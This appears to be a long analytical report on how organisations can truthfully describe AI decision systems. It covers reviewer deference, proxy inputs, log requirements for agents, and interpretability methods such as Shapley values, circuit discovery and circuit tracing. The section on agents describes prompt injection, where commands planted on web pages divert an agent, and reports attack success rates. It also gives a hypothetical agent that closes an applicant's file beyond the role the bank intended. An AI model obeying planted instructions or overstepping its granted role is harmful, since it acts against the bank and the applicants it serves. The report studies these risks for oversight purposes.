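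Reviewers may defer to a system's output for reasons other than laziness. The Defender says an output can sway them because people struggle to get past a first impression and tend to trust a machine's result over their own judgement. The report also quotes the legal scholar Winston Maxwell on incentives. An official may have to explain to a manager why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. In such an office, even competent reviewers could almost never depart from the output.

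### How an auditor could test a claim about role

An auditor can start by counting how often reviewers depart from the system's output. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, treats the approval rate as one of the main signs of over-reliance. The count should cover the cases where the output goes against the person, since an overall figure mixes these with easy approvals. If a bank's officers overturned 4 out of 1,000 refusals that the score recommended, the bank could hardly claim that the score was only one consideration among many.

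But a low rate is not conclusive, and the Defender warns against relying on statistics alone. The officers may have examined every file and agreed with the score because it was right. An auditor could separate agreement from deference by giving a sample of the same files to other officers with the score removed. If these officers approved 15% of the applicants whose scores fell in the refusal range, while officers who saw the scores approved 0.4%, the score would account for most of the difference between the two rates. This would hold even if the officers without the score made worse decisions, because the test measures the score's influence, not its quality.

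Why officers overturn the score also matters. If they do so only to correct typing errors, the score determines the outcome whenever the data are right. Officers who overturn it because of an employer's letter that the model never received are weighing evidence of their own. An auditor could also plant a few obviously wrong outputs and check whether anyone notices. The Affelnet committee in effect failed this test when it missed the 0.000.

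Timestamps are sometimes enough to show what role a system played. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian energy supplier that confirmed a customer's online application and rejected it about a minute later. The Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the steps and found that no human was involved in the rejection. In September 2025, it prohibited the credit bureau that calculated the score from calculating scores about the complainant for such automated decisions without consent.

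The Defender also puts forward a test by the legal scholar Liane Huttner that doesn't require measuring reviewers. If the output is clear, precise and complete enough to serve as the decision without anything added, the agency must follow the rules for fully automated decisions. This test is much easier to apply, since an auditor needs only the output, but it would also cover an agency whose officials review such outputs carefully. It might also miss a bare credit score, which becomes a decision only when a bank adds a pass mark. In such cases, the auditor would still have to find out what people did with the score.

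### What an input measures

An auditor can check a list of inputs against the data that reach the model. If a bank denies using postcodes, the auditor can look for a column of postcodes. But a list can pass this check and still mislead, because a field's name doesn't establish what it measures. SCHUFA's data include the number of addresses a person has used in business dealings. That number may be high because the person is avoiding creditors or because their employer keeps moving them, and the count alone doesn't show which. Arrest records pose the same problem, because they depend partly on how many offences people commit and partly on where the police patrol and what they write down.

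An input that carries information about something else is a proxy for it. The Defender of Rights gives the example of tampon purchases, which largely identify women within a certain age range. A model can learn such a pattern without anyone intending it. A shop could therefore truthfully state that its model does not receive customers' sex, and customers would wrongly conclude that the model could not treat women differently.

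An auditor can discover this, too, without inspecting the model's internals. If the auditor knows the sex of a sample of customers, they can try to predict it from the listed inputs. If the prediction works, the inputs contain information about sex, but the shop's model may not use it. The auditor would also need to compare how the model treats otherwise similar men and women.

Even an accurate account of how much an input counts can give the wrong idea of what it measures. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, consider a university that predicts students' results from test scores and calls the prediction academic potential. Better schools raise test scores and also help students later on, but the model does not receive school quality. For a simple linear model, the effect is:

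weight the model gives to test scores = effect of test scores with schooling held equal + (effect of school quality × rise in school quality per test point)

Suppose one more test point adds 0.2 to a student's final mark when schooling is equal, and one step up in school quality adds 1. Suppose also that students with one more test point went to schools that were on average 0.1 steps better. The model will give test scores a weight of 0.2 + (1 × 0.1) = 0.3, a third of which comes from schooling. If the university published that weight accurately but called it the weight of ability, it would be wrong, and the mistake would disadvantage students from poor schools.

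### How a forecast becomes a claim about character

In Mukundan and colleagues' main example, an employer trains a model to predict whether people will still be in the job after a year, and the model does well on past employees. Managers begin to describe a low score as evidence of poor diligence, and the employer proposes to reject low scorers automatically.

The model's record supports the forecast, at least for people like those the firm used to hire. It provides much less support for forecasts about applicants the old process would have turned away, because nobody knows how long they would have stayed. Even "stayed a year" needs a definition, since people who resign and people the firm dismisses both disappear from the payroll. The record also doesn't measure diligence, since how long people stay depends partly on working conditions and on what other jobs they can get.

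Suppose 60 out of every 100 low-scoring employees left within the year. Most of them may have been careless, or they may have been as careful as anyone else but lived far away and found work closer to home. A forecast that 60% will leave is exactly right in both cases. If the personnel files record only who left and not why, having ten times as many would not help the employer tell which explanation is true.

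Mukundan and colleagues state the point mathematically. Let *o* be everything the employer has recorded about an employee, including whether she left, and let *z* be her diligence, which nobody recorded. The files show how often each record occurs, written p(*o*). A theory about diligence adds q(*z* | *o*), the probability that someone with record *o* has diligence *z*. Together they give:

p(*o*, *z*) = p(*o*) × q(*z* | *o*)

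For any given record, the probabilities of all possible levels of diligence add up to 1, so summing the right-hand side over every value of *z* gives p(*o*), whichever theory the employer started with. A theory that leavers are lazy therefore fits the files as well as a theory that they are unusually hard-working. To choose between them, the employer needs another kind of evidence or an assumption it can defend.

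"Low diligence" would be a false description of the retention model's output even if the model were a scorecard that fit on one page, so the failure does not come from opacity. The employer also can't dismiss the phrase as loose talk among managers. If managers reject people for lack of diligence, they are using the score as a measure of diligence, and a truthful account of its role has to include that use.

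Mukundan and colleagues propose withdrawing the claim about character, including from the reasons given to applicants and from guidance to managers. The employer can say that it prefers people who are likely to stay, but it then has to defend that preference as a fair ground for rejection. An applicant who took a career break to care for a parent could at least argue with that preference, whereas she can hardly disprove a judgment about her character.

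Other systems can truthfully be described in stronger terms. Some models look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease is clinically defined and has visible signs, and researchers have tested these models against ophthalmologists' judgements. A hospital can therefore say that such a model detects the disease, but it would need further evidence to say that the model should guide treatment in a particular clinic.

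### When the system is an agent

A credit model receives the same fields for every applicant and returns a number. An agent now usually means a language model that works towards a goal in steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as web search or email. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent's inputs as users' instructions, results from its tools, material from its memory and messages from other agents.

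Suppose the bank has an agent prepare loan files. The agent reads each application, looks up the applicant's accounts, searches the web for her employer and writes a one-page summary for a loan officer. The bank can name these sources in advance, but it cannot know what they will contain. If the agent keeps its memory from earlier cases, its inputs may also include another customer's details.

Some of the text may also work as an instruction. Language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from other text they read, so someone can plant a command on a web page for an agent to find. Syed and colleagues report a test of 30 agents on 1,054 such attacks, and roughly one in four succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may resist better. But as long as such attacks sometimes work, the description "the agent acts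 on the bank's instructions" may be true for most files but false for a few.

The agent's role is just as hard to define. The bank would probably describe summarizing as preparation, but an officer who reads only the summary bases the decision on the agent's version of the facts. Mukundan and colleagues give a medical example, in which a summary changes "possible drug reaction" to "drug allergy" and the next doctor reads a suspicion as a diagnosis. They cite an evaluation of GPT-4 summaries of 100 emergency visits, which found invented content in 42% and clinically relevant omissions in 47%, although the average potential harm was low.

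An agent can also acquire a larger role partway through a task. If the bank lets it request missing papers and close any file that stays incomplete for two weeks, the agent will sometimes ask for a document that the applicant does not have and then close her file. It has then refused her a loan, although nobody at the bank meant to give it that power. The bank can still truthfully state the upper limit of the agent's role beforehand by listing which tools it may use and which actions need an officer's approval, but it needs a log to describe what the agent did in a particular case.

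### What the log must hold, and who has it

A log that could support a truthful account of one loan file would need at least the following.

| What the bank must be able to say | What the log has to record | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Which system handled the file | Model version and configuration on that date | Model provider, software supplier |
| What it received | Instructions, retrieved documents, tool results and memory, with the origin of each | Software supplier, bank |
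| What happened to its output | Thresholds, business rules and automatic edits | Software supplier, bank |
| What it did | Each action, and whether anyone approved it | Bank, operators of outside tools |
| What people did | What the officer saw and what she changed | Bank |

In their November 2026 article *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Jankov and Piernot write that business systems often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out but leave out the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents, the configuration and the thresholds. Suppliers update or replace the models they host, so a bank that investigates in the autumn why its agent closed a file in the spring may be unable to tell which model version did it.

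The records may also be scattered among the bank, its software supplier, the cloud company and the developer of the underlying model. Jankov and Piernot observe that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. OQ's lender was in the same position. The CJEU could solve her problem by placing the duty on SCHUFA, because that one firm had the missing information. With an agent, there may be no such firm. Before using the agent, the bank would need contracts that give it access to its suppliers' records and require the suppliers to keep them for as long as a customer might challenge a decision. Full records would contain a good deal of personal data, which the bank would have to protect.

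A complete log would show that a particular web page was among the agent's inputs when it wrote the summary, but not whether the page affected the summary. To find out, the bank could rerun the same version of the model several times with the page and several times without it, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

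## What makes a description of a model's reasoning accurate

A bank can rerun its agent with and without a web page to learn whether the page changed the summary, but not how the model got from the page to the summary. A printout of the model's weights and every number it computed while working on the file would answer that second question exactly. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) accept that such a printout is arguably a true account of any program, but not a useful one except for trivial problems.

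Any description shorter than the full computation has to leave numbers out or merge them. For example, "The model marked the applicant down because her account was new" replaces millions of multiplications with one claim, which will probably be wrong for some other applicant with a new account. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, it is computationally intractable to generate explanations that people can interpret and that faithfully replicate the model's predictions. Any description people can use is therefore a simplification, and it can be good in some respects and bad in others.

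### Five tests

**Intelligibility** is whether the people who need a description can follow and use it. A full printout of the model's computation fails this test but would pass the others, because it matches the process exactly, omits nothing, predicts the model's next output and is the same whoever prints it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only models with a handful of interacting components, though an engineer with software and a week to spend can handle more.

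**Faithfulness** is the degree to which a description matches the process that produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers should distinguish faithfulness from other desirable qualities and measure it by degree. They reason that no explanation may be able to meet a yes-or-no standard.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of a description that fails only on faithfulness. Suppose a model uses only age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race, so a simple rule based on race might reproduce nearly all of the model's predictions. The rule would be easy to understand, other analysts would find it in the same data, and it would keep working for new prisoners from the same population.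 But it would misdescribe how the model makes its predictions, because the model never receives anyone's race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, when it fitted a formula containing race to the scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

Not every use requires faithfulness. Sheh and Monteath suggest that a service robot might do better to give its user a plausible reason than the true one, but that investigators and regulators need the true one. Even a perfectly faithful description describes only the model. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that checking a model for accuracy and its explanation for faithfulness never establishes how the world works, because neither check examines the causes of what the model predicts.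 If a bank's model gives lower scores to applicants with new accounts, the bank can truthfully report that, but it has not shown that new accounts cause defaults.

**Completeness** means including everything the reader needs to see why the model gave this output and not another. Rudin's example is a saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of a photograph that most influenced a classifier. A map for a photograph of a dog might correctly highlight the dog. Anyone can read it, competent analysts might all produce it, and readers can correctly predict from it that painting over the dog will matter more than painting over the background. But in Rudin's illustration, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so a reader learns where the relevant pixels are but not what the classifier did with them.

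**Predictive success** is whether the description holds for cases its makers have not examined. Rudin mentions a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which marked images from one kind of machine. Suppose analysts had studied this network only on images from fixed machines. Their account of how it weighed shadows on the lungs might have been clear, faithful and complete for all those images, and a second team might have confirmed it. It would still have failed once the hospital started using a portable machine. Sheh and Monteath warn that analysts who fit an explanation to a model from outside can find out where the explanation fails only by trying more cases.

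**Stability** is the degree to which competent analysts who make different defensible choices reach the same explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how often such analyses of a small language model disagree, and argues that an audit is worth commissioning only because two auditors would reach the same conclusion. Careful analysts can reach different explanations even of a simple model, such as a credit score with three factors.

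### A credit score with three possible main reasons

Suppose a bank scores applicants on three facts, each worth 1 if true and 0 if not:

- *a*: the applicant has had the same job for two years;
- *b*: her account with the bank is at least a year old;
- *c*: she saves regularly.

The score is 5*a* + 3*b* + 4*bc*. The last term adds four points for regular saving, but only if the account is at least a year old. The refused applicant has 0 on all three facts, so she scores 0. The bank compares her with a reference applicant who has 1 on all three and scores 5 + 3 + 4 = 12.

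One analyst starts from the refused applicant and improves one fact at a time. The job adds 5 points, the account adds 3, and saving adds nothing because her account is too new for it to count. Another analyst starts from the reference applicant and takes away one fact at a time. The score falls by 5 points without the job, by 7 without the account because the points for saving are lost too, and by 4 without the saving habit.

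A third analyst uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the members of a coalition. The popular explanation tool SHAP applies the same idea to a model's inputs. The analyst turns the refused applicant into the reference applicant by changing the three facts one after another, notes how many points each change adds, and averages over every possible order. There are six orders:

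- The job adds 5 points in every order, so its value is 5.
- The account adds 3 points in the three orders where it comes before saving, and 7 in the three where it comes after. Its value is (3 × 3 + 3 × 7) / 6 = 5.
- Saving adds 0 points in the three orders where it comes before the account, and 4 in the other three. Its value is (3 × 0 + 3 × 4) / 6 = 2.

| Fact | Gain from improving it for the refused applicant | Loss from removing it from the reference applicant | Shapley value |
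|---|---|---|---|
| *a*: same job for two years | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *b*: account at least a year old | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| *c*: saves regularly | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 16 | 12 |

The main reason for the refusal is therefore the job, the account, or a tie between them, depending on the analyst, although all three can see the whole formula and none has made a mistake. They differ over how to count the four points that depend on the account and saving together. Improving one fact at a time leaves those points out, so the gains total only 8. Removing one fact at a time counts them twice, which gives 16. Shapley values split them equally and match the 12-point gap, but the equal split is a convention, since nothing in the formula assigns half of those points to saving.

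The numbers in the table are all correct answers, but to different questions. If the applicant asks which single change would have raised her score most, the answer is the job. If she asks which single shortcoming would lower an otherwise ideal applicant's score most, the answer is the account. "Your main reason for refusal was your job" isn't exactly false, but it doesn't state which comparison it relies on, so she will probably take it for the only answer. Telling her that saving made no difference would be worse, because although that is true for her today, saving will add four points once her account is a year old.

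The pass mark matters too, because she asked about a refusal, not a score. If the pass mark is 5, a steady job alone would have got her the loan. If it is 6, nobody with a new account can succeed, since the job and saving together earn only 5 points. An older account is then necessary, but it is not enough without either the job or saving.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that a model has no single correct explanation, because people want explanations for different purposes. But once an analyst has fixed the question, the kinds of answer allowed and the way of measuring error, it treats finding the best answer as an objective problem. A lender that owes applicants specific reasons could therefore choose its comparison in advance and state it in the letter. If it chose after seeing the results, it could give one applicant the job as the reason and another in exactly the same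 position the account, and defend both letters with correct arithmetic.

### When several explanations fit the same evidence

In the credit example, agreeing on the question is enough to settle the answer because everybody can read the formula. With a neural network, analysts may agree on the question and still find several incompatible explanations that fit all their evidence equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. The employer who could not tell from its personnel files whether people left through lack of diligence had the same problem. With a neural network, it can arise even though analysts can inspect every number in the network.

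Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm a network carries out and to find where in the network each step happens. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the field's own standards pick out one algorithm and one location in a network. The researchers trained a tiny network, with two inner layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

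The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways its units could be read as logical steps consistent with the units' activity. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when the researchers replaced the units' values with values from other inputs. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they could be placed in the network in 159 different ways.

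Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour, simplify it in the same way, and still name different algorithms or different locations, so these disagreements differ from the one among the three credit analysts. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew from two units to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks.

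Méloux and colleagues point out that toy networks like these differ drastically from large language models, but they think the burden of proof is on anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that it persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although the title suggests a milder reading, that different circuits carry out the same computation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in trained language models and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. If credit models behave similarly, explanations will be least certain for borderline applicants, who have the most reason to ask for them.

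An engineer may accept several explanations of a network if each one helps to predict and control it. But a bank required to describe its model truthfully would be claiming more than it knew if it picked one explanation out of thousands and presented it as the way the model works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit the evidence, which could still be informative. If the applicant's age plays no part in any of the explanations that fit a credit model, the bank can say with some confidence that the model doesn't use age. If some of them involve a proxy for ethnicity, the bank can't truthfully deny using one. Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar check for decisions, based on whether the action would be justified under every explanation that fits the evidence.

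### Evidence that could decide between explanations

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with one input, which is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. One analyst switches off B, finds that the network still works, and reports that A produces the output. Another switches off A and reports that B produces it. Each has found a circuit that reproduces every output, and neither circuit is simpler than the other. Deciding between the two reports takes a different kind of experiment.

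An analyst can decide between the explanations by forcing a unit to take a value it would not have taken. With the input at 0, setting A to 1 and leaving B alone changes the output to 1. If B alone determined the output, it would have stayed at 0, so that explanation is wrong. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that A alone determines the output. The only explanation left is that the network uses both units and either is sufficient. This example was easy because the analyst knew which two units to test. In a large network, where backup routes may operate only in certain contexts, finding the experiment that separates the explanations is an unsolved problem.

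In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, that respond identically when an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later. No number of such trials can distinguish them. They calculated that also recording one inner unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. A regulator who is only allowed to send test applications to a bank's model could therefore be unable to settle a question about how it works that someone with access to its inner workings could settle quickly.

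He and colleagues also tested claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that a few attention heads, components that move information between words, are enough to carry the answer to a certain kind of question at a stated success rate. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using a procedure designed to certify a false claim no more than 5% of the time.

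That result is compatible with what Méloux and colleagues found, because a claim that some set of three heads is enough requires only one such set, and there may be others. Proving that no smaller set is enough takes much more testing, since the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Testing all the pairs of heads in one model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. A bank could therefore show with fairly little testing that certain components are sufficient for a result, but it should avoid calling them the only ones that matter until it has done the longer test.

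A description can also go out of date without any visible change in performance. Three models of one family recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the middle-sized model needed exactly two attention heads to do so, while the smallest and largest needed three. Copies of GPT-2, an older language model, could need different numbers of heads even when they differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. A bank that retrains its model and gets the same accuracy therefore cannot assume that last year's description is still true.

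### Rudin's argument for models that explain themselves

Rudin would avoid most of these problems by not using opaque models for important decisions. She argues that a second, simpler model built to explain an opaque one either matches the original completely, in which case it could replace it, or is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people who cannot tell which cases fall in that 10% cannot trust the explanation or the model. A model that is interpretable by design, such as a short list of rules, needs no second model to explain it, because the rules are the calculation it performs.

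Rudin argues that using an interpretable model doesn't usually mean accepting worse predictions. On data from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to interpret the results let the team correct the data and improve its predictions significantly.

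The evidence on credit scoring is mixed. In the 2015 benchmark, methods that combine many models gained three to five points, which suggests that opaque models are sometimes more accurate. Rudin distrusts such comparisons because they hold the dataset fixed, which leaves out the improvements that come from understanding a model's mistakes.

She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of her rule would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Even the stronger rule is less strict than a requirement to describe the system truthfully, because a bank could keep an opaque model that slightly outperformed every interpretable scorecard, whether or not the bank could explain a single refusal.

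### Replies to Rudin

The dilemma holds for an explanation meant to reproduce the whole model, but a narrower statement about an opaque model can be exactly true. The bank might truthfully say "the model does not receive postcodes" or "with $14,000 in the account and everything else unchanged, the model would have approved you". Neither statement covers enough of the model to replace it. Such statements risk being incomplete rather than wrong, and the bank can partly fix that by saying more.

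The 90% argument also needs qualifying, because a bank that holds both models can run them on the same applicant and see whether they disagree. An explanation that gives the right output for the wrong reason, as the rule about race did, is much harder to catch. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) quotes critics who call explanations added afterwards "fool's gold" and dismiss them as rationalisations. These critics have this second problem in mind, so their objection would remain even if agreement between the models rose to 100%.

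A more ambitious reply is that an approximation can be true at its own level. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science relies on deliberate distortions. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interact, which is false, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. London's Tube map straightens the tunnels, but passengers can still use it to reach the right station. Sullivan contrasts these with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution in which deposits from roads spread only five kilometres while those from farms travelled much further. That simplification overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the modellers later removed it. A distortion is acceptable, then, when it preserves whatever makes a difference to the question being asked.

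Suppose the bank in the credit score example shortens its formula to 5*a* + 3*b*. For the refused applicant, the short formula gives the exact effect of any single improvement, so it is enough if she plans to change only one thing. It fails if she keeps her account for a year and also starts saving, because her real score would then be 7 and the short formula gives 3. The bank could honestly use the short formula as long as it also told her that the result may be wrong if she makes more than one change.

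Sullivan applied her standard to the leading methods, which rank inputs by importance or describe what would have changed the result, and found that they often failed it. Approximate explanations can be accurate, but a bank would have to show that its own explanation distorts only what does not matter to the applicant.

The other main reply is that interpretable models may not exist for some tasks. Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests. A photograph is millions of pixels, none of which means anything alone, and the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Three rules about age and prior offences can match COMPAS, but that gives little reason to expect that a readable set of rules could summarise a loan file. Rudin concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder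 to define there. She still thinks developers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, for instance by having a model reason from comparisons with earlier cases.

So her rule could well force the bank to replace its credit model with a scorecard, if one performed as well. The bank could keep the language model that prepares its loan files until somebody built an interpretable one that wrote equally good summaries. A description requirement, however, makes no exception for tasks that only an opaque model can do, so the bank would have to describe the language model accurately or go back to having people read the files.

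## How well interpretability methods supply such a description

If the bank keeps the language model that summarises its loan files, someone has to find out how the model internally turns a file into a summary. Mahale considers the search for circuits the branch of interpretability with the most mature tools. It is the obvious place for a company to look when a regulator wants to know more than the model's inputs.

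### How researchers find a circuit

A standard exercise uses GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and a point of grammar. Given the words "After Anna and Paul left the office, Paul sent an email to", the model should continue with "Anna". The model has 144 attention heads and 12 blocks that process the information at each word. Some 32,491 connections link these parts to one another and to the model's input and output. To find the circuit that picks the right name, an analyst goes through roughly these steps:

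1. Choose a measure of the behaviour, such as how strongly the model prefers "Anna" to "Paul".
2. Write an altered prompt in which the preference should disappear, for example by making a third person, Chris, send the email.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but replace the signal on one connection with the signal from the altered prompt.
4. Record how far the preference for "Anna" falls.
5. Repeat this for the other connections, rank them by their effect, and keep those that matter most.
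6. Disable everything else and check that the remaining part still produces the behaviour.

Testing every connection separately is slow, so the usual tools estimate all the effects at once. They calculate how quickly the measure would change if each signal changed slightly.

Analysts make choices at nearly every step. In step 3, they could set the signal to zero or to its average value. In step 5, they have to choose a cut-off. In step 6, they could instead disable the circuit and measure how badly the rest of the model performs, which is a different test. Researchers have published good reasons for several of these options, and two careful analysts could easily choose differently.

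### What changed when Mahale varied the settings

Mahale measured how much these choices matter for a company that has to file a description with a regulator. The August 2026 study crossed seven kinds of choice on the GPT-2 grammar task, taking every option from a published implementation. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the analysis plan and the success thresholds, and drafted an abstract for each of the two possible outcomes.

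The plan had 18,480 combinations of settings. One of the seven search objectives crashed every time because of an error in the software library, which left 15,840. No circuit met the cut-off in 8,279 of these. For each of the remaining 7,561, a fixed program converted the circuit into a short statement modelled on the AI Act's Annex IV. The statement specified whether the behaviour occurs mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether few or many components carry it out.

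These analyses produced nine different statements. If *N* is the number of analyses and *n* the number that produced a given statement, the share of pairs that disagree is:

disagreement = 1 − (sum of *n*(*n* − 1) over all nine statements) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

The most common statement, that many components in the early layers carry out the behaviour, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The second most common, that a few components in the late layers carry it out, came from 28.5%. Two analyses picked at random would both produce the most common statement about 17% of the time (0.411 × 0.411) and both produce the second about 8% of the time. Matches on the other seven statements add about 2%, so two analyses agree in roughly 27% of pairs and disagree in the other 73.2%.

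Some of this disagreement arises because the analysts are answering different questions, as the three credit analysts were. One analyst may test whether a circuit works alone, while another tests the model without the circuit. Using the same evaluation metric removes this source of disagreement. It helped more than standardising any other single choice, but 59.4% of pairs still conflicted.

| What the analyses have in common | Pairs that disagree |
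|---|---|
| The model and the task only | 73.2% |
| Also the random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Also the way of disabling connections | 70.1% |
| Also the evaluation metric | 59.4% |
| Also the size of the circuit, with the statement naming only the layers | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of equal size, with the statement naming only the layers | 38.2% |

Each row after the first adds one condition to the model and task, independently of the other rows. The last two rows show that the circuits carry information, since they agreed more often than random circuits of the same size. But 27.1% is still above the 20% limit Mahale set beforehand, even though the statement had been narrowed to naming a region of the network.

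*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that different circuits often do the same thing, which would make the disagreement harmless, but Mahale found that these circuits were not interchangeable. The median pair shared only 4% of their connections. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of the test examples, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right.

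A careful analyst might reply that something that fails half the time should not be called a circuit. Circuits at the bottom of the size range answered only about half the examples correctly, and the smallest, with ten connections each, made up a third of the total. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, and all 2,067 circuits with 10,000 connections led to the same description. But each of them contained nearly a third of the network, and the description was only that many components in the early layers are involved, which is very little information.

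### A standard for filing such evidence

Mahale proposes a test that a regulator could apply without deciding which settings are correct. The company lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, cites a source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then runs all the combinations and reports how often the most common statement appears. With a tolerance of 20%, the company may file that statement only if at least 80% of the analyses produce it. Tolerances of 10% and 5% require at least 90% and 95%.

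Mahale tried six versions of the GPT-2 statement, at three levels of detail for both the person overseeing the system and a person affected by its decision. In the versions for the overseer, the most common statement had a share of between 41% and 48%. The least detailed version for the affected person came closest to meeting the loosest tolerance, but still missed it. That version allowed only two possible statements, and the more common one had a share of 72.9%.

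This seems a sound test of stability, and a regulator could adopt it at little expense. It would need a safeguard against companies listing only the settings that agree. It also rewards vagueness, since every analysis would support the statement that the behaviour occurs somewhere in the network. A false statement can also pass if every defensible analysis contains the same error, as happened with the rule about race that seemed to explain COMPAS. A regulator would therefore need to test separately whether the statement is faithful and whether it is informative enough to be worth filing.

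A provider can probably satisfy Annex IV without describing any circuit, so failing the test would not necessarily keep a product off the European market. Mahale's result matters to a provider that does tell the regulator which mechanism inside the network produces a behaviour.

The study's main limit is that it tested only one task on one small, old model. Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m, a similarly small model of a different design, but had not run it when the paper appeared. Nobody knows whether disagreement rises or falls in larger models. The 73.2% is also a share of combinations on a grid, not the chance that two working analysts would disagree. Real analysts copy one another's settings, so they may agree more often, though not necessarily because they are right.

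The cut-off removed 78% of the analyses that tested whether a circuit works alone, but almost none of those that tested the model without the circuit. The second kind made up a quarter of the planned analyses and just over half of the results, so a different cut-off could have changed the headline figure in either direction.

### Tracing a single answer in a commercial model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) presents a method developed at Anthropic for much larger models. A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so a list of active units explains little. The researchers therefore trained a second network, whose units are rarely active, to imitate the model's processing blocks. Many of these units, called features, respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a particular rhyme. For a given prompt, the analyst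 graphs which features influenced which others on the way to the answer, removes the weaker links, and sorts the remaining features into labelled groups.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento".

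This is good evidence for a description of reasoning, because the description correctly predicted how the original model would respond to an intervention. But the graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The description "the model worked out the state and then its capital" is therefore true, but it omits a shortcut that operated at the same time. Lindsey and colleagues found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they studied.

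The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even there, the findings cover only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They conclude that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully, and that their diagrams are simplifications that depend partly on the analyst's judgement.

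One difficulty is that the analyst studies an imitation of the model. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the processing blocks in an 18-layer research model with readable ones. The modified model predicted the same next word as the original on half of the test prompts, after they had excluded the easiest ones. To analyse a single prompt, they add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly. But nobody can interpret the correction, and two networks that give the same output may reach it by different steps.

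The graphs also leave out why the model attended to some words and not others. If the bank traced one sentence of a loan summary, it might learn that the word "bankruptcy" in the file had contributed to the sentence, but not why the model had attended to that word rather than to ten years of regular repayments. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) added this information to the graphs four months later.

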